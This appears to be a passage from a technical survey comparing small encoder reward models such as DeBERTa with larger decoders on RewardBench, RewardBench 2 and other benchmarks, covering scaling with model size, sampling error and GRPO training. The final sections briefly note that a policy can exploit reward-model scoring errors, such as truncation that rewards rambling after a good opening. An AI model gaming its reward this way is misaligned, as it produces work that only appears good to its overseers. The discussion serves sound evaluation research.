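The DeBERTa model beats reward models 16 to 30 times its size on the two sources it had trained on, but comes last on the other two test sets. UltraRM, a 13B decoder that had trained on SHP, leads on those two by a wide margin. A developer could therefore make either model look better by choosing the test set.

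The 33.8% accuracy on SHP is below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, and with 1,741 pairs the gap can't be due to chance. The model must be giving higher scores to something that Reddit voters dislike, perhaps the tone of an assistant.

### How RewardBench works

RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) avoids some of the disagreement by using pairs in which one answer is worse for a reason people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Its four main sections contain 2,985 pairs, mostly from existing tests, and people verified the labels. The reward model scores the two answers separately.

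The Chat section has 358 pairs with large differences in quality, such as an answer from GPT-4 Turbo against one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, of which 319 come from a test named LLMBar. In those 319, the worse answer is written to mislead. It reads well but responds to a slightly different request. For example, if a user asks for a recipe without nuts, the worse answer might be a well-organized recipe with almonds.

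The Safety section has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, the better answer is a refusal. In the other 250, the prompt only sounds dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a computer process, and the better answer is a helpful one.

The Reasoning section has 984 code pairs and 447 mathematics pairs, and each group counts for half of the score. The code pairs cover six programming languages, and each contains a correct program and a buggy one that often differ by only a token or two. Each mathematics pair contains a human-written reference solution and a wrong solution from a language model.

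### Encoder scores on RewardBench

The section scores below come from Lambert and colleagues. The code column is the average over the six languages. All the models date from 2023 except ArmoRM, the 2024 decoder that ranked first in their table.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mathematics part | Code part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large, 0.4B | 83.2 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 34.0 | 4.3 | 63.7 |
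| PairRM, 0.4B | 90.2 | 52.2 | 40.1 | 49.0 | 33.3 | 64.7 |
| OpenAssistant's Pythia, 1.4B | 88.5 | 48.7 | 65.3 | 77.5 | 95.1 | 60.0 |
| OpenAssistant's Pythia, 6.9B | 92.5 | 37.3 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 44.7 | 72.4 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 98.0 | 45.6 | 85.8 | 58.0 | 34.9 | 81.1 |
| UltraRM-13B | 96.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 45.4 | 79.5 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 96.1 |

Both encoders do well on easy chat, though the decoders of 7B and above do better. In that section, the DeBERTa model gets 99.0% right when choosing between answers from GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca, but only 41.1% on a subset where the better and worse answers have the same average length. More than ten other models exceed 90% on that subset. Length, or something correlated with it, probably accounts for much of the DeBERTa model's high score elsewhere in the section.

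On the 319 misleading pairs in Chat Hard, the DeBERTa model picks the right answer 14 times (4.4%). Reversing all its choices would give 95.6% accuracy, so it detects a difference between the answers but scores the wrong one higher. Decoders of the time have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Starling-RM-7B gets between 24% and 49% on the four groups of misleading pairs, while PairRM gets between 32% and 57%.

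PairRM is weak on safety because it tends to score compliance above refusal, whether or not the request is harmful. When the request is offensive, it scores the refusal higher in only 1 of 100 pairs. When the prompt only sounds dangerous, it correctly scores the helpful answer higher in 95.2% of pairs. The cause is probably the training data, since a later version, Better-PairRM, scores the refusal higher in 94 of the same 100 offensive pairs. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa does much better than PairRM on safety and also scores above the 13B UltraRM.

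The mathematics scores are a poor measure of mathematical ability, although they look like the strongest evidence against small encoders. OpenAssistant's 1.4B Pythia scores 95.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, scores 67.3%, but it is implausible that the Pythia model checks proofs better. Human reference solutions differ in style from a language model's, and a reward model that gives the reference style lower scores can fall far below 50% even if its scores don't depend on the argument at all. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of the reasoning pairs may contain such misleading cues.

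Code is a fairer comparison because the two programs in a pair are almost identical in style. The encoders average about 64%, slightly above the 1.4B Pythia and well below the 7B and 13B decoders. PairRM's scores are steady across languages, from 59.8% to 68.3%. The DeBERTa model gets 100% in Python, 82.3% in Go and 0.6% in C++ (one correct pair out of 164). The subsets contain the same problems translated between languages, so an ability to find bugs can't explain these differences. A formatting cue or a fault in the scoring run is a much more likely cause, so the model's 63.7% average is weak evidence of its accuracy on code.

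### The combined chat score in TinyRM's comparison

Pan compares TinyRM with the same DeBERTa model and lists it at 82.8% on chat, 38.5% on reasoning and 73.4% on safety. She describes the chat figure as a weighted average of Chat and Chat Hard. Weighting the original section scores by their numbers of pairs gives

$$\frac{358\times 83.2+456\times 22.8}{814}=49.4.$$

Later scores for the same model might explain part of the gap, and the reasoning and safety figures also differ from the original ones (34.0 and 75.1). But later scores can't explain all of it if each pair counts equally. Even with every easy pair correct, the model would need 69% on Chat Hard to reach 82.8%, which is more than the 57.2% Starling-RM-34B scored there. The combined figure must therefore be weighted mostly toward the easy section.

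The difference matters to anyone choosing an encoder from that table, because a chat score of 82.8% puts the older DeBERTa ahead of the specialist TinyRM, which scored 78.8%, while 49.4% is about what guessing would give. If Pan weighted all the models in the same way, the comparison between them is valid for chat that is mostly easy, but it shows little about how any of them handles a misleading answer. Using 49.4% as the DeBERTa model's chat score would also lower its overall average in her table from 64.9 to 53.8.

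### Tests of style, correctness and language

Some later benchmarks focus on the faults that RewardBench exposed. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model can detect a small error in an otherwise good answer, and whether it scores a correct answer higher even when the wrong one is more attractively presented. For example, a plain reply with the right dose of a medicine should score higher than a reply with headings, bullet points and the wrong dose. Of nearly 40 reward models tested, even the best had difficulty beating random guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. A DeBERTa model that gets 14 out of 319 misleading pairs right would probably do badly on such a test, though its result may depend on the particular style.

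Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE; Frick and colleagues, 2024) tests correctness and preference separately. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares PPE's two parts with other benchmarks. The correctness part takes questions from existing tests and offers more than two answers to each, so it resembles best-of-n sampling. The preference part uses new prompts from people and measures agreement with human choices. A reward model can do well on one part and badly on the other, and which part matters depends on how the developer will use the model. A filter for tutoring answers has to identify correct ones, while a reward model for a chat assistant also has to predict which answers people prefer.

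Scores in English may not hold in other languages. In *M-RewardBench* (2024), which covers more than 20 languages, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Gemma 2 9B has almost the same average, but its scores vary far less between languages. An encoder pretrained mostly on English could lose more accuracy outside English than the Llama model, so a developer with multilingual users should test each language separately.

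### RewardBench 2 and its leaders

RewardBench 2 is harder than the original because each prompt normally has three wrong answers alongside the right one. The reward model has to score the right answer highest, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the prompts are also unpublished requests from real users, so a model is less likely to have trained on them.

Malik and colleagues built six domains with 1,865 prompts in total and gave each domain equal weight in the average score. The last column shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading model in their paper.

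| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | made-up or subtly wrong facts | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | a rule such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | the final answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | correct refusal or compliance | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | whether the answer stays on the request | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | any of several right answers against wrong ones | 81.2 |

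The Ties domain checks the spacing of scores as well as their order. For the request "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score both "red" and "green" above "brown". The gap between right and wrong answers should also exceed the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring right answers. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.8 and "brown" 0.5, the model passes. If "green" scores 0.9 instead, the model still ranks both right answers above "brown" but fails on spacing, because "red" and "green" differ by 2.1 and "green" and "brown" by only 0.4. In training, the second set of scores would push the policy towards "red" much harder than away from "brown".

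The leading model averages 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scores 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scores 76.5, though Google and Anthropic have since replaced both. None of the 21 leading models in Malik and colleagues' main table is an encoder. EvalForge reported averages of 32.0 for OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large encoder and 25.3 for its own encoder, both far below all of these models.

Scores on tests with one right answer in four are hard to compare with ordinary preference accuracy. They can be roughly converted if the rewards a model gives to right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. A model that wins 80% of pairs would then pick the right answer out of four about 61% of the time. Under the same assumption, a score of 32.0 corresponds to winning about 57% of pairs, and 84.1 to about 93%. The conversion ignores the special scoring of Ties, but it gives a fair idea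 of the gap between a 2023 encoder and a 2025 decoder. The two models also differ in training data and age, so the gap doesn't show how much size contributes.

### DeBERTa and 7B reward models on one dataset

Comparing models on one dataset removes some of these differences. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra fine-tuned ten models on Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs and tested them on 8,550 others. They trained each model twice, first on the text alone and then with four extra numbers for each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it contained a refusal, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt.

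| Starting model | Text only | With added features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large, 0.4B | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| OpenAssistant's Pythia, 6.9B | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, already trained on inference | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large trained for helpfulness, 0.8B | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Pythia, 70M | 0.60 | 0.68 |

With the text alone, the encoder's preference accuracy is two to three points higher than that of the two 7B-class decoders. The encoder had an advantage because OpenAssistant had already trained it on Anthropic's data, while Lambert and colleagues say that the Starling models had not used that data. Even so, the result supports the claim that a 0.4B encoder can keep up with 7B decoders from 2023 on familiar chat pairs, though it doesn't show that the encoder would keep up on code, on misleading answers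 or against newer decoders.

The gain from the added features is harder to believe. Toxicity alone raises the DeBERTa model's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.78, similarity alone to 0.77 and length alone to 0.75. But in the same paper, these features hardly differ between chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and their similarity scores are nearly identical. The paper's refusal detector flags about 72 to 73% of answers in both groups, so many that it may be counting ordinary phrases as refusals.

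Oprea and Bâra argue that weak features can help in combination, and their scoring formula allows this because it multiplies the features by parts of the encoder's vector. For example, a refusal might raise an answer's score when the prompt is dangerous and lower it otherwise. This is possible, but an encoder already reads the prompt and the answer, so it could learn such a rule from the text. The paper gives no error bars for the accuracy gain. A developer who wants to try the method should repeat the training with the feature values shuffled between answers, because if accuracy still rises, the features aren't the cause.

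### Sampling error

Many published differences between reward models are smaller than the error that comes from testing on a limited number of pairs. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $N$ independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. At 80% accuracy, RewardBench's 358 chat pairs give a standard error of 2.1 points and a margin of about 4 points in either direction. The 1,431 reasoning pairs give a margin of about 2.

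The margin of error given for reasoning is too small. Mathematics supplies less than a third of the pairs but half of the score, which raises the margin to 2.2 points. The code pairs also repeat the same 164 problems in six languages. If a model's success on each problem were identical in all six, the benchmark would in effect have 164 code pairs, and the margin would be 3.6 points. Small subsets have much larger margins. The easiest MT-Bench group in the Chat section has 28 pairs and a margin of about 15 points at the same accuracy.

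Two models tested on the same pairs allow a more sensitive comparison, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose two encoders take the 358 chat pairs. The first alone is right on 30 of them, and the second alone is right on 18. The first encoder's lead is 12 pairs, or 3.4 points. The standard error of that lead depends mainly on the 48 pairs where they differ:

$$\frac{\sqrt{48-12^2/358}}{358}=1.9\text{ points}.$$

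The margin of error is 3.8 points, so the first encoder's lead could still be due to chance. The developer needs to save each encoder's result on every pair to calculate this, because the two accuracies alone don't show whether the encoders differed on 12 pairs or 120.

On RewardBench 2, an average near 30 has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. OpenAssistant's 32.0 is therefore better than guessing, but EvalForge's 25.3 is not measurably better. A larger test set reduces this sampling error, but it doesn't correct labels that favour one style or show how much accuracy would change if the developer retrained the encoder with another random seed.

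### Batch size, padding and rounding

The same reward model can get different scores on the same pairs. Lambert and colleagues' paper lists UltraRM-13B at 58.6% on Chat Hard in one table and 55.5% in another. On Anthropic's 221 HHH pairs, LLM-Blender reported 185 correct for UltraRM, while Lambert and colleagues' figure of 79.6% corresponds to 176. Since the pairs didn't change, the differences must come from the software, the text template or the settings, not from sampling error in the usual sense.

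Batch size is one possible cause. A mask should keep the padding tokens in a batch out of the calculation. If the mask is missing, or if the pooling step averages over the padding, the score of a short answer depends on the length of the other inputs in its batch. Decoders have an extra risk because their head uses the last token's vector, and a mistake can make it use a padding token's vector instead.

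Even with a correct mask, an answer's score can vary slightly with the shape of the batch, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order. This usually does no harm, but the two answers in a RewardBench code pair can differ by a single token and so get almost the same score. Rounding can then make the scores equal. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so 1.203 and 1.206 round to the same value. RewardBench counts a tie as an error, because the better answer must score higher to win. A program that counted ties as wins would report a higher accuracy from the same scores.

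Lambert and colleagues publish the batch size and settings for each model online, so others can repeat the test under the same conditions. A developer can check an encoder by scoring a few hundred pairs one at a time in 32-bit arithmetic, then scoring them again with the batches and number format planned for real use. If the preferred response changes in more than a handful of pairs, the developer should look for a masking error before comparing the encoder with other models.

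The published Safety scores also appear to contain an averaging error. Lambert and colleagues say they weight the Safety subsets by number of pairs, with 154 for prompts that a model should refuse and 250 for harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. With those weights, PairRM's subset scores average 47.7%, but its published section score is 40.1%. Swapping the weights gives 40.1% and also reproduces the published scores of the DeBERTa model and ArmoRM. The apparent swap lowers PairRM's score by 7.6 points because PairRM favors compliance on nearly every prompt. Correcting it raises the DeBERTa model's score only slightly, from 75.1% to 75.9%.

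### Overlap between training and test data

A reward model trained on the test pairs can memorize their labels. Direct copies are easy to find, but training and test data can also overlap because they share sources. RewardBench takes its chat pairs from two public tests, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and Lambert and colleagues warn that some models may have trained on them. Someone who builds a preference dataset from prompts in public benchmarks may unknowingly include some from these two.

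Malik and colleagues dealt with this by starting from unpublished prompts and checking that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. But their benchmark has not changed since its release, and later datasets may contain its prompts. A developer should therefore search the encoder's training data for every test prompt, including near copies with a changed name or number, and remove the matches before training. For a published encoder whose training data is unavailable, the only safe test pairs are new ones. Two hundred pairs generated by the developer's own policy and labelled by two people give a margin of error of about 5.5 points at 80% accuracy, which is small enough to detect an encoder that performs at chance.

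## How preference accuracy changes with model size

The gap on RewardBench 2 between the leading 8-billion-parameter decoder and OpenAssistant's encoder reflects differences in training data, backbone and age as well as size. To isolate the effect of size, a team has to fine-tune several sizes of one backbone family on the same preference pairs and run the same tests on each. Three recent projects have done this with decoders, at sizes from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

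### Points per doubling

The sizes in a family rarely grow in even steps, so it helps to divide each gain in accuracy by the number of doublings it took. If a model with $N_1$ parameters has accuracy $a_1$ and a larger one with $N_2$ parameters has accuracy $a_2$, the gain per doubling is

$$g=\frac{a_2-a_1}{\log_2(N_2/N_1)}.$$

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for code from three sizes of Qwen3, a family of decoders from Alibaba. On RM-Bench, the models score 78.83 at 1.7B parameters, 82.86 at 4B and 84.05 at 8B. The increase from 1.7B to 4B adds 4.03 points over 1.23 doublings, or about 3.3 points per doubling. The doubling from 4B to 8B adds 1.2 points.

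Gains always shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, but this only partly explains the slowdown. The share of pairs the model gets wrong also falls more slowly, by about 16% per doubling of model size in the first step and by 7% in the second.

Whether gains shrink with model size depends on the measure, however. When the same three models picked the best of eight programs, the average share of coding problems solved was 38.16%, 39.82% and 44.15%, so the gain per doubling in size rose from 1.3 points to 4.3. Elsewhere the paper gives 42.88% for the 8B model, which would make the second gain 3.1 points, still larger than the first. With only three sizes and no repeated runs, a bend in the curve is weak evidence that larger models have stopped helping.

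### Skywork-Reward-V2 from 0.6B to 8B

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a longer sweep in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 decoders of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same 26 million preference pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss and the same learning rate and batch size. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3, so the gain per doubling of parameters fell from 2.9 points to 2.1 and then 1.5.

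The average does not show the large differences between domains. The last column below gives the mean gain per doubling over the whole range of 3.7 doublings.

| What the test measures | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, RewardBench 2 | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 10.4 |
| Factuality, RewardBench 2 | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 5.8 |
| Focus, RewardBench 2 | 79.4 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 4.5 |
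| RM-Bench, style favours the wrong answer | 54.8 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| Safety, RewardBench 2 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 2.6 |
| Precise instructions, RewardBench 2 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics, RewardBench 2 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 1.4 |
| Human votes, PPE | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 1.4 |
| RM-Bench, style favours the right answer | 90.3 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 0.4 |

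Increasing model size helps most on Ties, which tests the spacing of a reward model's scores as well as their order. The gain on factuality is easier to explain, because a reward model can't detect a wrong date unless it has stored the right one, and larger networks store more facts.

The small gain in mathematics is more surprising. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs drawn from other tests, the 0.6B and 8B models both score 82.1 in mathematics and differ by only one point in reasoning, while knowledge rises from 62.3 to 70.1. One possible reason is that a solution shows its steps, so the model can judge some of it from the text alone. The JudgeBench coding scores don't rise steadily (59.5, 71.4, 66.7, 73.8), but they are all multiples of 1/42, so that part of the test probably has 42 pairs and the drop from 71.4 to 66.7 amounts to two of them.

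CodeScaler shows the same pattern even though its additional training used only code. Between 1.7B and 8B, it gains 8.6 points on RM-Bench's chat pairs, where the worse answer contains an inserted factual error, compared with 5.2 in mathematics and 3.8 in code. This does not independently confirm the pattern, because Zhu and colleagues started from the Skywork reward models and trained them further on about 52,600 pairs of correct and incorrect programs. CodeScaler scores 2.2 to 2.7 points above the Skywork model at each size, so its gains with size come mostly from the Skywork models.

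The two papers also give different RM-Bench scores for the 1.7B Skywork model. Liu and colleagues report 78.7, and Zhu and colleagues report 76.6. This 2.1-point difference is about as large as the gain from doubling model size, so a curve that combines scores from different papers can show a trend that comes entirely from differences in test set-up.

### Different backbones at the same size

Liu and colleagues also trained reward models from Meta's Llama models, and these results don't fit a single curve. The average is 72.3 at 1B, 77.1 at 3B and 85.8 at 8B, a gain per doubling of 3.0 points from 1B to 3B and 6.1 points from 3B to 8B. The two smaller models lie almost exactly on the Qwen3 curve, but the 8B Llama scores 6.5 points higher than the 8B Qwen3 on the same data, which is more than Qwen3 gains between 1.7B and 8B. The 8B Llama is from version 3.1 and the other two are from version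 3.2, so the larger gain from 3B to 8B may have more to do with how Meta trained the models than with their size.

The gain from size varies even more among Google's Gemma models. On the curated Skywork data, Gemma 2 rises from 74.0 at 2B to 82.8 at 9B, about 4 points per doubling. Gemma 3 rises only from 76.3 at 1B to 77.1 at 4B, or 0.4 points per doubling, and its 1B model scores higher than a 7B Qwen2.5 (75.4). The paper labels the 1B Gemma 3 as instruction-tuned but not the 4B, and that difference could hide the benefit of size.

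The gain per doubling of model size therefore ranges from 0.4 to 6 points across families that share their preference data. A developer can use the Qwen3 figure of about 2 points as a rough expectation, but it is specific to those backbones and tests.

### WorldPM from 1.5B to 72B

In 2021, Anthropic pretrained preference models on votes from public forums before fine-tuning them on human labels. This let the models learn from fewer labelled pairs, but according to *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic had only about 5,000 human preferences and tested on pairs from the same source. Wang's team at Alibaba and Fudan University tried the idea on a much larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5 decoders of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as preferred.

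Instead of accuracy, they mainly tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on other test sets as training went on. The results fall into three groups.

On adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer reads well but is wrong or off topic, the loss follows a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the training data cuts it by a similar percentage. On pairs with a checkable answer, whether more data helps depends on model size. The 1.5B model does not improve on any of the six tests. The 7B model improves slightly on simple programming and following instructions, but gets worse on graduate-level science questions and a harder code test. The 72B model improves on all six. On pairs that record people's or GPT-4's opinions, more training data does not help any of the models, and the 7B and 72B models perform about equally.

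The 1.5B result is relevant to encoders because that model is more than three times the size of DeBERTa-v3-large. If the same holds for encoders, training on millions of extra forum pairs would help them detect evasive answers but not check code or facts.

### Noisy labels and preferences for style

Part of the weak trend on opinions comes from the labels. Suppose a reward model sides with the majority of people on a share $a$ of pairs, and a single label departs from the majority with probability $e$. If these two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is

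$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+(1-2e)\,a.$$

The measured gain is therefore the real gain multiplied by $1-2e$. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to $e=0.164$ and a factor of 0.67 if the rate of disagreement is the same for every pair. A model that improves from 80% to 84% would then appear to gain only 2.7 points. Correcting the PPE votes in the table by this factor raises the gain from 1.4 to 2.1 points per doubling, still far below the 5.8 for factuality.

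Better labels seem to restore some of the effect of model size. On a private set of human judgements, Liu and colleagues measured 71.0% agreement for their 1.7B model and 75.6% for their 4B model. That is a gain of 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the same two models on the PPE votes. However, if the same annotators labelled both the private set and the training data, models that had learned their standards would have an advantage on that set.

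Style also explains part of the effect of model size. On RM-Bench, the 0.6B Skywork model scores 35.5 points lower when style favours the wrong answer than when it favours the right one. For the 8B model, the gap is 21.8 points. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their larger models relied less on length and formatting. Relying less on length can lower accuracy on a test whose labels reward long answers.

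To correct for this, they fitted each test's labels to a combination of the model's score difference and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. A model is then not penalized for ignoring length, because the formula accounts for the preference for length separately. With the correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on Chatbot Arena votes but still slightly worse on GPT-4's judgements.

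Their training records also show that the model relied less on length as training went on. Early on, it was right on 82% of the pairs where people preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while its accuracy on the second rose slowly for the rest of the run. A reward model trained on 50,000 pairs may stop before much of that improvement, in which case its bias towards long answers would come from too little training as well as too few parameters.

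### Better data against more parameters

Good data can outweigh a very large difference in model size. The 1.7B Skywork model averages 75.2, compared with 73.8 for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open reward model in the comparison. The 1.7B model scores higher on five of the seven benchmarks and lower on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. On RewardBench 2, the 70B model scores 74.1 on factuality and 86.2 on Ties, compared with 65.8 and 48.7 for the 1.7B model. Size also helped most in these two domains within the Qwen3 family.

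The advantage depends on curation as well as volume. In an early version of the project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs without improving their reward model. Over eight earlier rounds of collection, the average score rose from 70.0 to 72.2 with the original labels, but from 73.0 to 83.0 when the team removed doubtful pairs and reversed labels that their checks contradicted. An 8B model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the data they had at the time, outscored the previous 70B leader.

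More careful labeling produced larger gains in accuracy. The starting reward model averaged 71.0, and labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised that by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to each request should contain, and to 3.2 with a full procedure that included search engines and code execution. A gain of 3.2 points is about what one and a half doublings of model size would add at the rate seen between 1.7B and 4B. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human guidance added 0.1 points.

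The source of the pairs also matters. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B decoder separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. It scored 84.4 on RewardBench with StackExchange, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora.

They also fine-tuned 7B and 72B decoders on several public datasets, which allows a direct comparison between the effects of training data and model size. The models below were not trained on forum data, and their scores are corrected for style. The smaller dataset, HelpSteer2, has about 7,000 pairs, and the larger, a mixture from the RLHFlow project, has about 800,000.

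| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Simple programs (MBPP-Plus) | 72.2 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 82.3 |
| Mathematics, PPE | 71.0 | 69.9 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics, RM-Bench | 70.7 | 72.8 | 76.6 | 87.8 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 72.7 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 |

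The 7B model trained on the larger dataset beats a 72B model trained on the smaller dataset on programming, both mathematics tests and human votes. It still trails on academic knowledge, as the 1.7B Skywork model did on factuality. Preference pairs can train a reward model on which responses to score higher, but they seem to be a poor way to add facts the backbone lacks.

In the table, some benefits of size also appear only with enough data. When trained on 7,000 pairs, the 72B model is slightly less accurate than the 7B model on programs, but with 800,000 pairs it is 7.2 points better. Results on the two mathematics tests differ sharply even though their problems come from the same dataset, so any claim that size helps with mathematics should specify the test. Accuracy on harmlessness is lower with the larger dataset, and lower still with the larger model. More parameters do not help when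 the training and test labels use different standards for a good answer.

### What the decoder curves imply for encoders

All these models are decoders larger than DeBERTa-v3-large and ModernBERT-large. The domain pattern probably carries over to these encoders, because its likely causes don't depend on the direction of attention. If so, moving from a base-size encoder to a large one should improve accuracy most on factual errors and least on ordinary chat preferences.

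How much accuracy improves with model size is much less certain. In OpenAssistant's results, accuracy rises by 1.2 points per doubling of non-embedding parameters on WebGPT and 3.0 on summaries between DeBERTa-v3-base and the first version of DeBERTa-v3-large. TinyRM's specialist models gain 5.7 points per doubling between 150 and 400 million parameters, but Pan tuned the settings separately for each size and showed the models both answers at once.

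Preference accuracy at two model sizes gives a slope but can't show where the gains level off. Pan wrote in 2025 that the scaling laws of encoders on preference data were an open question, and that answering it would require more trained models. The 2026 CodeScaler sweep doesn't answer it because the sweep includes only decoders.

Extending a decoder curve down to DeBERTa's size overestimates the score of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large reward model on RewardBench 2. The Qwen3 models gain 4.7 points per doubling in size between 0.6B and 1.7B parameters. DeBERTa-v3-large, with 434 million parameters, is about half a doubling below the smallest of them, so the extended curve gives a score of about 59, but OpenAssistant's model scores 32.0.

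Much of that 27-point error probably comes from the preference data, which was older and far less carefully checked than Skywork's. The backbones also differ. Qwen3 has a different pretraining task and newer pretraining text, and Liu and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, while DeBERTa-v3 was built for about 512. The size comparison is uncertain too, because DeBERTa has 304 million parameters without its embedding table, and the decoders' counts would need the same adjustment. Given these differences, a score of 32.0 is not evidence that an encoder trained on Skywork's pairs would do equally badly.

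A developer choosing among finished models doesn't need to know how accuracy changes with size. The 0.6B Skywork decoder scores 61.3 on the same benchmark and uses roughly 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as DeBERTa-v3-large, excluding both models' embedding tables. For general chat, the Skywork model is the safer choice unless it is too slow or needs too much memory.

A developer who plans to train an encoder can measure how preference accuracy changes with size by using the Ettin family, whose encoders were all pretrained on the same text. One pass over 50,000 pairs takes about 50 minutes for ModernBERT-large on an RTX 4090. If time grows in proportion to parameters, Ettin encoders of 17, 68, 150 and 400 million and 1 billion parameters would together take about three and a half hours. Each size needs its own learning-rate search and at least two or three random seeds, since one collapsed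 run would look like an effect of size. The developer should also train the 150-million-parameter encoder again on half the pairs. If that lowers accuracy more than switching to the 68-million-parameter one, the next part of the budget should go to better labels and more pairs rather than a larger encoder.

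## Using an encoder to train a policy

PPO and GRPO need a score for each answer, which a pointwise encoder provides directly. A joint-pair scorer is better suited to iterative DPO, which needs only a winner and a loser. With either kind, the policy can learn to exploit scoring errors that did not show up in tests on held-out pairs.

### One GRPO step with a pointwise scorer

The policy first samples several answers to a prompt. The training program converts their tokens back to text, removes the markers of the policy's chat format and tokenizes each prompt and answer again for the encoder. The layout of this input should match the encoder's training data exactly, including the separators. If the policy writes out its reasoning before answering, the program should normally remove the reasoning, unless the encoder's preference pairs contained it.

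Suppose four replies to the panicking speaker score 1.8, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean $\mu$ from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so the four advantages are 1.47, 0.18, −0.37 and −1.29. The update changes the probability of each reply's tokens in proportion to that reply's advantage.

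Dividing by the standard deviation is convenient because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural unit, but it can amplify noise. If the replies had scored 1.018, 1.011, 1.008 and 1.003, the advantages would be the same, so an encoder that scores the replies almost equally would change the policy as much as one that separates them clearly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, although they rarely saw very small standard deviations in their runs. A simple precaution is to skip any group whose scores differ by less than the encoder's rounding error.

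PPO doesn't compare each answer with a group of others, so the developer has to normalize the scores in advance. One way is to score about a thousand of the reference policy's answers, then subtract the mean of those scores from each score during training and divide the result by their standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation should stay fixed, because if the program kept recomputing the mean, the average reward would stay near zero however much the policy improved.

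The KL penalty comes next. Li and colleagues give a simple form for GRPO,

$$\tilde A_i=A_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

With $\beta=0.05$, a tenfold rise in the best reply's probability lowers its advantage from 1.47 to 1.36. Because $\beta$ applies here after the scores are normalized to a common scale, the same value is a reasonable starting point for another encoder. In PPO without normalization, an encoder whose scores spread twice as widely needs twice the $\beta$ for the same effect.

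### Answers that exceed the encoder's context

Truncating an answer at DeBERTa's 512-token limit makes the reward depend only on the text before the cut. GRPO still applies the answer's advantage to every token, including those after the cut, so a rambling conclusion becomes more probable whenever it follows a good opening.

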